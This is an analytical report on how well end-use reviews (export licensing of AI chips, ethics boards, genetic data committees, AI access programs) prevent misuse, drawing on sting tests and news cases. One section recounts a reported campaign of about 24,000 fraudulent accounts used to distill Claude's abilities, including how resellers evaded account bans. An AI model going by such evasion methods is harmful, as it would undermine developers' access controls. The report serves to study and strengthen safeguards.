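# How Well End-Use Reviews of Technology Licensees Prevent Misuse

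## What an end-use review is and what it is meant to stop

An end-use review is a case-by-case decision on whether a named party may have a technology for a stated purpose. Some reviewers also check what the party later does with it. Governments review exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses, committees review experiments on people and requests for genetic data, and some AI developers review who may use their riskier models. In each case, a supplier controls the technology and a licensee gets access to it. The end user is whoever finally uses the technology, and may be unknown to the supplier.

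### One application from start to finish

Suppose a Thai flood-forecasting company wants 500 advanced AI chips from a US manufacturer and says it will use them to predict river levels for farmers and insurers. Before it can ship them, the manufacturer needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of goods with civilian and military uses. In November 2026, BIS named Thailand as one of five countries with a raised risk of diversion, which means passing a technology from an approved holder to an unapproved user or place. The license requirement comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

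The review starts by identifying the parties to the export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines by their roles. The purchaser makes the deal, the ultimate consignee receives the goods abroad, and the end user uses them. A freight forwarder cannot be the ultimate consignee or the end user. The forecasting company fills all three roles, which makes this case easier than many. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the export regulations that governs licensing, officials weigh each party's reliability and consider any available intelligence. If they have doubts, they can make a pre-license check, a visit to establish who the company is and whether the application is accurate. If the company or the Thai government prevents the visit, officials take that into account.

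The review also covers purpose. The company signs a statement for the Bureau of Industry and Security that describes the intended use, the nature of its business and how many years it has dealt with the seller. It promises not to resell or reexport the chips against the rules, and it acknowledges that a false statement can bring a fine or prison. The statement may be on preprinted letterhead, but officials do not treat the letterhead as evidence of who signed or what the goods are for.

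End-use reviews still depend heavily on what buyers say. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* that they may generally rely on a customer's statements unless a red flag appears, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. A flood forecaster would raise a red flag if it had almost no business history or turned down routine installation. The November rule also requires sellers of advanced chips to investigate their customers, including any ownership or control from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

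If officials approve the sale, they set its terms. The license covers only the item, the uses and the parties in the application. It caps the number and value of the chips and generally lasts four years. Officials may add conditions, for instance that the company may not rent the chips to outsiders, and the manufacturer must pass these on in writing. (US export law calls the manufacturer the licensee, since it holds the license. In the wider sense that fits all kinds of review, the licensee is the party that gets access, here the forecasting company.)

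US officials can easily hold the chips back only until delivery. Before then, they can stop a shipment at any stage and order a carrier to unload or return it at a port of call. After the chips arrive, officials can make a post-shipment verification, a visit to check whether the chips are there and being used as promised. BIS calls this visit one type of end-use check.

BIS can respond to a breach by suspending or revoking the license without notice, and further penalties may follow. Revocation stops any chips that have not yet shipped but does not affect the 500 already running in Thailand.

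A full review has six parts: identity, purpose, terms, delivery, later checks and a response to a breach. Other kinds of review emphasize different parts, and some leave several out.

### Four settings

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export licensing but does not decide alone. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each make their own recommendation. An agency that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, and disagreements can go as far as the President. BIS has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it upward, though time spent on a pre-license check generally does not count. For some goods and destinations, reviewers start with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved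 certain AI chips for China, such as Nvidia's H200, from that presumption to case-by-case review, on conditions that include the buyer screening remote users. End-use checks can still follow the formal decision.

An ethics board must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States this is an institutional review board, or IRB. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A majority of the members present must approve a study, unless it is low-risk and qualifies for expedited review. The board weighs the risks to the people in the study against the benefits, but it is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so its review does not cover what others later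 do with the results. The full board normally reviews a study again at least once a year, but by default this stops when only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains.

Data access committees decide which researchers may use a sensitive dataset, and for which projects. At the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, a researcher who wants restricted genetic data writes one or two paragraphs about the planned work, and the researcher's institution also signs the request. Under the NIH agreement, the researcher may use the data only for that project and only in ways the original participants consented to. Any new use requires a new request. NIH may refuse a project with significant potential to harm those participants or national security. Access lasts one year, after which the researcher must renew it or close the project.

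*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave an early account of restricting access to AI models by having people use them through an interface the developer controls, without ever receiving a copy. A trusted access program gives vetted users AI capabilities withheld from the public. In such a program, one company can supply the model, review the applicant and the stated purpose, and then monitor the use itself. It can reconsider its decision for as long as the account stays open.

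Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are the best-known family of behavioral-use licenses, which are copyright licenses or contracts that let anyone use a model except for listed purposes. Strictly speaking, they involve no end-use review, because nobody checks who the user is or judges a stated purpose before the download. The developer publishes the model and the terms together, and any checking happens afterward, if somebody notices a breach and chooses to act. These licenses are still worth comparing with end-use reviews because they rely almost entirely on written terms to prevent misuse.

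### How a review can fail

The flood-forecasting company could go wrong in three quite different ways.

- It was a front from the beginning. There are no farmers and no forecasts, and officials approved a bad applicant.
- It is a real forecaster that keeps to its purpose for a year, then takes a military contract and runs weapons simulations on the same chips. This is licensee misuse, a forbidden use by the approved party itself with no transfer to anyone else.
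- It is a real forecaster that runs short of money and sells 200 chips to a broker. This is diversion.

Different parts of the review address each kind of misuse. Checking an applicant's identity and purpose might expose the front company, but it cannot uncover a plan that an honest applicant has not yet formed. An inspector who counts chips would notice that 200 are missing but could miss the weapons simulations, since every chip is where the license allows it to be. Somebody has to look at what the machines are doing to catch that misuse.

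The working documents make the same distinctions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) lists unauthorized use and diversion as separate possible meanings of an "unfavorable" inspection result. The NIH agreement has one clause against trying to identify the people in a dataset, which is licensee misuse, and another against passing the data on. Export law also treats lying to obtain a license as a separate kind of wrongdoing. BIS regards a license obtained with a false statement as void from the day of issue, whereas an honestly obtained license stays valid until officials suspend or revoke it, or it expires.

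The categories can overlap. A front company that always meant to resell is both a bad applicant and a diverter, so a count of diverted goods is not enough to tell whether the screening or the later control failed. Diversion can also happen through remote access. Suppose the Thai company keeps all 500 chips but rents computing time on them to a firm in China. An inspector would find every chip in place, but this is still diversion because an unapproved user now has the use of the technology. Under the November 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule, a data center needs a license to begin supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips arrived before it took on those customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

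### What control the supplier keeps

How much a supplier can do about any of these failures depends heavily on what it handed over.

A buyer who resells a physical good, such as a chip, no longer has it, so an inspector can in principle discover that it is missing. Recovering it is harder, because it is in another country and officials need cooperation even to look at it. After shipment, the supplier's leverage is mostly its ability to withhold further shipments, repairs and upgrades. A buyer who needs none of these has little to lose from being cut off.

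Copied files are harder for a supplier to control. An NIH guide, *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, directs approved researchers to instructions for downloading data from dbGaP, the agency's genetic database. A researcher who has downloaded the data can give a copy to a colleague or a stranger and keep the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. NIH can cut off access to its database, but it cannot erase downloaded copies. It has to rely on the researcher, the institution and the threat of losing future access. The same problem arises with downloadable AI models released under a responsible-AI license, and their developers may not even know who has a copy.

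A hosted service leaves the supplier with the most control. The user sends requests to a machine that the supplier runs, so the supplier can log them, refuse some and close the user's account. As Shevlane notes, the supplier can also withdraw a capability that later turns out to be unsafe. But cutting off access prevents only future use and cannot take back a dangerous answer the user has already obtained.

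A technology can also be exported as a good and then sold as a service. The US manufacturer ships the 500 chips, but a firm that rents time on them is buying a service, which the Thai company can cut off. This is one reason to put license duties on data center operators, as the November rule does, though it also means relying on an operator that may earn money from the customer it should cut off.

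### What "prevent" means

People who say a review prevents misuse may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The plainest way a review prevents misuse is blocking, in which the reviewer turns away an applicant who would have misused the technology. The number of refusals does not show how much misuse was blocked, because some refused applicants had honest plans and others may have gone to a different supplier. Turning away or delaying a legitimate applicant is a false refusal, which counts against the review. Covert tests, in which testers pose as applicants, provide better evidence because the testers know which applications are bad and can count the ones that get through. However, these tests cover only the tricks that the testers thought to try, and they do not show how often real wrongdoers apply.

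A review may also deter misuse. A front company might not apply because it expects a visit, or a real forecaster might turn down a military contract because it fears losing its supply of chips. Several features of existing reviews could have this effect, including the prison warning on the buyer's statement and NIH's practice of publishing each approved researcher's name and project. Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the misuse that was avoided. A researcher needs a comparison, such as misuse before and after a review began, or among similar users with and without one, and has to rule out other reasons for the difference.

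The last meaning is stopping misuse early, when the supplier or an inspector discovers it after it has begun and ends it before it does its full harm. The useful evidence here is how long the misuse ran, what the user had already obtained, and what share of all misuse the checks found. The share is the hardest to measure. A supplier that closes 50 accounts for misuse may have caught nearly all of it or very little, and it cannot tell which from its own records. It needs an independent way to find the cases it missed, such as planting known violations or tracing harms back to the users who caused them.

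## Checking who the applicant is

An identity check should stop applicants like the front company in the Thai example, which had no farmers and no forecasts. Testers have sent many false applicants through such checks, so the evidence here is better than for most other parts of a review. It suggests that reviewers who only read documents stop few determined cheats, and that those who call the issuing office or visit the premises stop considerably more.

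### What the check establishes

A reviewer can begin with the Thai business register. An entry for the forecasting company proves little more than that somebody filed the forms and paid the fee. Anyone who wants a company with a clean record can form a new one or buy an old one that has never traded.

The reviewer next checks the address. Many honest small companies register at their accountant's office, so a shared address is little reason for suspicion. But 500 AI chips need a room with a lot of power and cooling, and a visitor can see whether the address has one.

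Ownership is harder to check. The shareholders may be other companies, some of them in countries that keep owners' names secret, and the reviewer has to follow the chain to the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. For advanced chips, ownership matters more than location. Sellers need a license to supply a subsidiary of a China-headquartered firm anywhere outside the United States, as BIS confirmed in a statement reported by Quartz (2026). A Malaysian address therefore doesn't rule out the need for a license.

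The reviewer also compares every name with government blacklists. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for US goods and usually won't get one. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. Software can do the comparison in seconds and catches applicants who use a listed name, but it misses a new company set up by the people behind a listed one.

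These checks describe the applicant on a single day. Owners can sell their shares a month later, and governments keep adding names to their lists. The Defense Department added some Chinese companies to its list only after US officials had cleared them to buy AI chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

An identity check also cannot reveal intent. An established company with real offices can pass and still divert what it buys, as US prosecutors allege happened with servers made by Super Micro. A well-made front company is even harder to detect because all its documents are genuine. Someone with a genuine passport holds the shares on another person's behalf, and the reviewer has only circumstantial evidence, such as a lack of staff or revenue.

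### Shell companies by email

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman tested how hard it is to get a company that nobody can trace. They ran field experiments on firms that form companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should collect proof of who their customers are. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They varied the customer's profile at random so that they could attribute differences in the answers to the profile.

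Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The more useful results came from varying the emails at random. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some added that breaking them carried penalties. Neither made firms more likely to comply. When the customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules, demands for certified documents fell sharply. To suggest a corruption risk, one profile described a consultant on government contracts from a country with a reputation for bribery. Fewer firms answered this customer, but those that did were less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more careful with a customer whose profile hinted at terrorist financing, and offered that customer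 fewer anonymous companies.

These were first replies to an email, and the researchers did not complete the purchases. Some firms that asked for nothing at first might have asked for a passport before taking payment, so 22% may overstate how many would have completed an anonymous sale. But a dishonest customer needs only one willing firm. If each reply has an independent 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for nothing, a customer has about a 71% chance of finding such a firm with five replies and about a 92% chance with ten.

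The company named on an application form may be one that its owner bought by email, so a reviewer who checks only that the company exists has learned little about who is applying.

### Investigators with a fictitious company

For *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), investigators from GAO, the congressional auditor, used a front company and invented identities to buy night-vision scopes and parts with uses in nuclear weapons and guided missiles. They avoided export review by buying from sellers inside the United States, who needed no export license and generally had no legal duty to check a domestic customer's background. The investigators then mailed dummy versions of some items abroad, and nobody stopped them.

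GAO's tests of radioactive material say more about identity checks themselves, because the investigators faced different checks each time.

*Nuclear Security* (2007) describes how investigators set up two fictitious companies and applied for licenses to own industrial gauges containing radioactive sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, mailed one company a license within 28 days and never visited it. The investigators altered the license to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. The other company applied to a state regulator, which said it would visit before deciding, and the investigators withdrew the application.

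By the time of a 2016 report, also titled *Nuclear Security*, regulators were visiting applicants. GAO applied three times using new fictitious companies and got one license. In that case, the official visited the site but accepted the company's promises about what it would do there later. The investigators used the license to get one supplier to agree to sell to them, then altered the license and got a second supplier to agree. Together the two orders would have given them a more dangerous quantity than the license allowed.

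For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO investigators forged a license, sent copies to two suppliers through shell companies, and paid the invoices. Both suppliers shipped the radioactive material, but the investigators refused the deliveries and it was returned. Suppliers already had to confirm licenses for larger quantities with the regulator that issued them, but not for the quantity GAO ordered. GAO recommended extending the requirement to cover that quantity.

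In GAO's 2007 and 2016 tests, the one application that regulators handled without a visit succeeded, while only one of the four that involved a visit or the prospect of one did. The forgery worked because nobody phoned to check it. Five applications is a very small sample, and GAO's investigators are probably more skilled than most cheats.

### Customers for made-to-order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order usually screen both the sequence and the customer. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested this screening, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them (*Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2024).

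A provider could have stopped an order by recognizing the sequence or by doubting the customer, so each shipped order means both checks failed, and the test can't measure how weak the customer check was on its own. It does show that, as with shell companies, a refused customer could shop around. Even if the two providers that did not ship had excellent checks, there were 36 others to try. Screening was also largely voluntary in the United States at the time, and a provider that asked more questions than its competitors risked losing honest customers to them.

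### The approved Chinese handlers of the H200

Export licensing should be a tougher test of applicants, since one agency sees all the applications and can draw on intelligence. The case-by-case policy for Nvidia's H200 chips gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a chance to use both advantages.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the conditions the following January. An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese purchaser has export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Only the compliance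 condition concerns the purchaser, and it covers how the purchaser checks others, so checking the purchaser itself is left to the officials who review the application.

Officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to license records released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list, and they account for roughly 31% of the approved chips.

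Those approvals do not show that identity checks failed. Tencent's identity is well known, and appearing on the Defense Department's list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. Whether officials should have approved sales to these companies is a question of policy. The chips that officials did not approve don't show whether identity checks worked either, since officials may cut quantities or leave applications pending for reasons unrelated to identity.

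New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS approved to assemble H200 chips into AI computers, is a better test. In November 2026, reporters from The New York Times went to its listed address in a Beijing industrial park and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and nearby property managers had no record of it, according to their report, which The Business Times in Singapore ran as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix was 17 months old. Chinese corporate records tied its owners to a private equity fund that the US government had blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts who read the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

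It was the second such case. In September, the Times had reported that Maginfra, another approved company, had an apparently unused office, according to Times of AI's summary of the newspaper's findings, *NYT* (2026). Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. A BIS spokesman told the Times that the bureau carefully reviews all applications for national security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers. An Nvidia spokesman said it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology and that China strictly limits H200 imports. As summarized, neither spokesman explained the empty offices. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

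The reporting shows that basic checks on the address and owners turned up plain warning signs at a company that had passed a national security review. An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, because a young company might be waiting to move in or work from somewhere else. Nor has anyone shown that New Matrix or Maginfra diverted a chip. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" so far. US officials can read corporate records without the Chinese government's cooperation, which they need for a formal visit.

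The public record does not show whether the officials missed the signs or saw them and approved the company anyway. There is some reason to suspect haste. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that some approvals came over other agencies' objections.

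The way the two companies entered the deal was also a warning sign. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators under oath that Chinese customers had asked for Maginfra and New Matrix to be added as assemblers. That summary comes from two chairmen who openly criticize Nvidia. If it is right, the buyers chose the middlemen who would handle the chips, which is a good reason to look at those middlemen more closely.

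Checking New Matrix against a blacklist would probably not have helped. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November for a year, so the rule was not in force when officials approved New Matrix. Even that rule would not have covered a company whose owners merely had ties to a listed fund, so somebody had to read the records and make a judgment.

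### What Nvidia knew about its customers

BIS relies on sellers to do much of the checking, and Nvidia's own checks have drawn heavy criticism. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers follow the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

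Most of the argument is about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and that the Singapore authorities have investigated. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Teter said that neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue raised red flags when Nvidia took it on as a customer. He later put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sell list (in October 2025, by his account) after it refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian facilities for compliance. But Nvidia does not automatically tell the server makers that use its chips when it adds a company to that list, so a customer it has turned away could still try to buy from a server maker that doesn't know about the listing.

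Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the company in the Senate. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes Nvidia has never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. US Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence of Nvidia breaking the law, according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026).

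The main question is how much a seller has to find out about its buyers. Huang's defense rests on what Nvidia believed, but a seller that asks few questions can sincerely believe that its buyers are legitimate. Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that the law required the company to know its buyers. The export regulations partly support this view, because they define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable and allow officials to infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. But a prosecutor would have to show that Nvidia deliberately avoided them, and failing to notice that a new customer has no revenue might be only carelessness.

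A chip seller that checks only the customer it bills may learn nothing about who uses the chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) points out that Nvidia booked 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue, $23.7 billion, to customers billed in Singapore, while less than 2% reflected shipments there. The gap isn't evidence of smuggling. Nvidia said that customers centralize their invoices in Singapore, which is common and legal.

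### Twenty-four thousand accounts

A chip seller has relatively few large customers and could, in principle, visit them all. AI developers that sell access online cannot.

*Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

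The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Many of them may have seemed unremarkable individually, and Anthropic found the campaigns by connecting accounts to each other. It then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters had used most. Developers often make these routes easy on purpose, to help people with little money or paperwork.

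Like any supplier's own count, these figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught.

### What costs a cheat most

Not every check costs a cheat the same, and the expensive ones for a cheat are not always expensive for the reviewer.

Confirming a document with the office that issued it probably gives the most protection for the least effort. A phone call or database search can catch a forgery like GAO's in 2022, and a cheat then has to apply to a regulator for a real license. The check adds little work for honest applicants. Asking for more documents without confirming them mostly burdens honest applicants, because a cheat can forge the extra documents too.

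A visit costs a dishonest applicant more than any other single check. Besides renting an address, which is cheap, the applicant has to pay for suitable equipment and staff who can answer questions, all before knowing whether the application will succeed. The visitor needs to insist on seeing the equipment, as GAO's one success in 2016 shows. Visits are also expensive for reviewers, so they make most sense for large or dangerous orders.

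Blacklist matching is the easiest check to evade, because a cheat often needs only a new company name. Tracing owners is harder to evade, though not the hardest. It would have raised questions about New Matrix, but a better-organized cheat could have found owners with no visible ties to a blacklisted fund. Finding such owners takes time, and the cheat has to trust them not to keep the shares they hold on paper.

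The number of online accounts a cheat needs matters more than how hard each one is to get. A check that costs $50 to get past is trivial for one account but would add $1.2 million to the price of 24,000, while an honest user pays only once. This is one argument for the identity verification OpenAI requires in its program for cybersecurity users, although a reseller can recruit real people to lend their names.

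These checks burden some honest applicants more than others. A large university or an established manufacturer has audited accounts, a long trading history and a compliance office to fill in the forms. A startup may have no revenue, few staff and a rented desk, and in its paperwork it looks much like New Matrix. A rule of refusing every young company without revenue would have stopped both New Matrix and Megaspeed, but also many genuine businesses. The rarer cheats are among applicants, the more genuine businesses such a rule would refuse for each cheat it stopped.

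Judging applicants by nationality and occupation can also hurt honest people. The terrorist-financing profile in the shell company experiments was a consultant for Islamic charities from a country associated with terrorism. Many honest charity workers fit that description. Firms that ignored the consultant's emails were turning such people away without asking for documents that might have cleared them.

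A pre-license check can also delay a decision, because it generally stops BIS's 90-day clock. A small buyer far from the nearest US official could wait a long time for a visit, but may still prefer one to a decision based only on the application, because a working server room is better evidence than anything a new company can put on paper.

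## Judging the stated purpose: ethics boards, data committees and spyware sales

Judging an applicant's purpose is harder than checking identity because reviewers have little evidence beyond what the applicant writes. In medical research, genetic databases and spyware sales, reviewers have rejected some plainly harmful proposals. They have been much worse at catching applicants who described one project and meant another, and in the best-documented cases outsiders reported the problem.

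### What a committee has to go on

A researcher who wants to experiment on people sends the ethics board a protocol, which sets out who will take part, what the researchers will do to them and what could go wrong. The board also reads the consent form. Typically, one or two members study everything closely and lead the discussion, then the board asks for changes and votes.

US ethics boards take their criteria from section 46.111 of the federal research rules, called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. A board must find that the researchers will keep risks to participants low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the researchers will choose participants fairly and get their informed consent. Where relevant, the board also looks for plans to monitor safety and protect privacy.

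A board can answer most of these questions from the protocol. A doctor on the board can see, for example, if the researchers plan a spinal tap where a blood sample would do. But the board can't tell from the protocol whether the researchers will follow it, or whether they want the results for a purpose they have left out. Continuing review has the same weakness, because the board relies mostly on the researchers' own account of enrollment, problems and changes. The board could learn more by sending someone to watch the research, which the rules allow.

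### The harm an ethics board may not weigh

Even a board that correctly guessed a harmful application might have no grounds to refuse. The Common Rule says a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it assesses risks. Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) includes the rule's own example, the effect of research on public policy. The Justice Department's copy of the rule in the eCFR has the same sentence.

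An ethics board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor, but it is not allowed to count the harm that somebody could later do with it. Suppose a team wants to film volunteers and train software to recognize people by the way they walk. The board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and the team would store the videos securely. If a member objected that a secret police force could use the finished software to follow dissidents, the chair could correctly rule the objection out of order.

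There is a reasonable case for the limit. Almost any finding could eventually have bad effects, and a board of doctors and local volunteers would mostly be guessing at them. If boards could weigh such effects, members could also block research whose conclusions they disliked, for instance on drug policy. But the limit also leaves most of the misuse discussed here, in which somebody uses a legitimate result or tool to do harm, outside the board's job.

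Many projects never reach an ethics board. Under the Common Rule, a study of existing data generally doesn't count as research on people if the researcher can't readily identify them. A scientist who downloads genetic records without names may therefore need permission only from whoever holds the data.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University tried to fill part of this gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in a 2021 paper of the same name. The review first covered grants from the university's AI institute. Researchers had to submit a statement describing the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about each one. A panel of faculty from several fields read the statement and could send it back with questions. The institute released no money until the researchers had completed the review.

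The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, unrepresentative datasets, and dual use, meaning that a result could serve both good and harmful ends. An ethics board could not have pursued dual use very far. In surveys and interviews after the first year, every researcher who answered was willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the plausible range for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%.

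These opinions come from people who had applied to the program for money. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the finished projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, so nobody knows whether the review reduced misuse. The review also relies on researchers to describe the dangers of their own work, which probably helps those who haven't thought about misuse but does little to stop anyone who intends it.

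### The same study before different boards

Boards that judge proposals reliably should usually agree about the same protocol. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz tested this in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982) by having 22 university boards review three deliberately flawed protocols. The boards applied ethical, scientific and consent standards inconsistently.

Lee Green and colleagues ran into the problem with a real study, described in their 2006 paper *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. The low-risk study would observe how 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics followed treatment guidelines. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full committee, and one refused it as too risky. Getting through the reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

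Some of this variation may reflect local conditions, but the same observational study is unlikely to have been harmless at one clinic and unacceptable at another. The refusal looks like a false refusal, and most of those staff hours were a burden on honest researchers. Since 2020, most federally funded studies that run at more than one US site have had to use a single board. This saves a lot of time, but it also hides disagreement between boards and makes the choice of board matter more.

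A dishonest sponsor would choose its ethics board carefully. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how investigators tested the system with fictitious companies, counterfeit documents and an invented medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen. They sent the fake trial to three real boards. Two were scathing, and one member thought it the most dangerous proposal that board had ever received, according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, found it "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously.

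The investigators also invented an ethics board, and the Department of Health and Human Services accepted the paperwork naming it as the overseer of their research. Coast announced the following month that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often a bad study gets approved. The two refusals show that a board can recognize a danger described in the proposal. They are weaker evidence that a board can detect lying, because the members' quoted objections were to the gel, and a competent fraudster would have described something that sounded safer.

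Federal inspectors are unlikely to find a weak ethics board quickly. The United States has about 2,300 boards, and one of the agencies that oversee them aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The Food and Drug Administration also inspects boards. Inspectors from both agencies check whether a board followed the rules, but a board can follow all of them and still approve bad research.

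GAO also concluded that neither agency had assessed how effective the boards are. Penn Medicine's *The Problem* cites this finding in calling for such assessments. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of US boards in 2011 and found plenty of evidence on how boards differ but very little on whether they protect participants.

### What a data use agreement adds

When a data access committee approves a project, a data use agreement makes the stated purpose contractually binding. The researcher's university usually has to sign too, and it has more to lose than one professor does, because the data holder can cut off data access for all its other researchers.

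UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, uses a fairly strict agreement that runs for three years and is not negotiable. Institutions may not sell the data or pass them on, must delete them when the project ends, and must declare every year that they are complying. UK Biobank can audit the deletion.

These terms make misuse easier to punish but do little to reveal it, because the institution under review submits the yearly declaration itself, and someone who lied in the application can lie again in the declaration.

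### Race science with children's data

NIH holds data from two large studies of children's brains. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, or ABCD, has followed more than 11,000 children with scans, tests and DNA samples since 2015. An older study in Philadelphia covers about 9,500. In the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, McIntire (2026) reconstructed how a group of fringe researchers obtained both datasets.

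In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for the Philadelphia data. He said he was studying differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. Emails that emerged in a later lawsuit show that he was working with people who wanted to compare the intelligence of races, and that they coached him on the application. One of them, a graduate student named John Fuerst, called studying sex differences "a sneaky way" to get the data. Another, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard, suggested hiding the nature of further studies behind "usual medical terms."

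NIH approved the request. Pesta and Fuerst analyzed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Pesta also uploaded the children's genetic data without permission to a foreign laboratory to predict their skin color. In August 2019 the group published a paper claiming that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably because of their genes. Mainstream geneticists reject this work as unscientific. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says he wanted to improve Black people's lives.

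The committee could not have told from the list of files Pesta requested whether he planned to study sex differences or race, because both kinds of study need the same scans, test scores and DNA. A reviewer might have learned more by looking up his associates, who had published on race and intelligence. But they were ineligible for the data, and the group needed only one member with a university post to apply. Cambridge Analytica had obtained its Facebook data through an academic in a similar way.

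Within a month of the paper's publication, NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. This mistake was much easier to avoid than the first approval, because NIH needed only to check its own files. NIH did not answer the newspaper's question about why it had approved the request.
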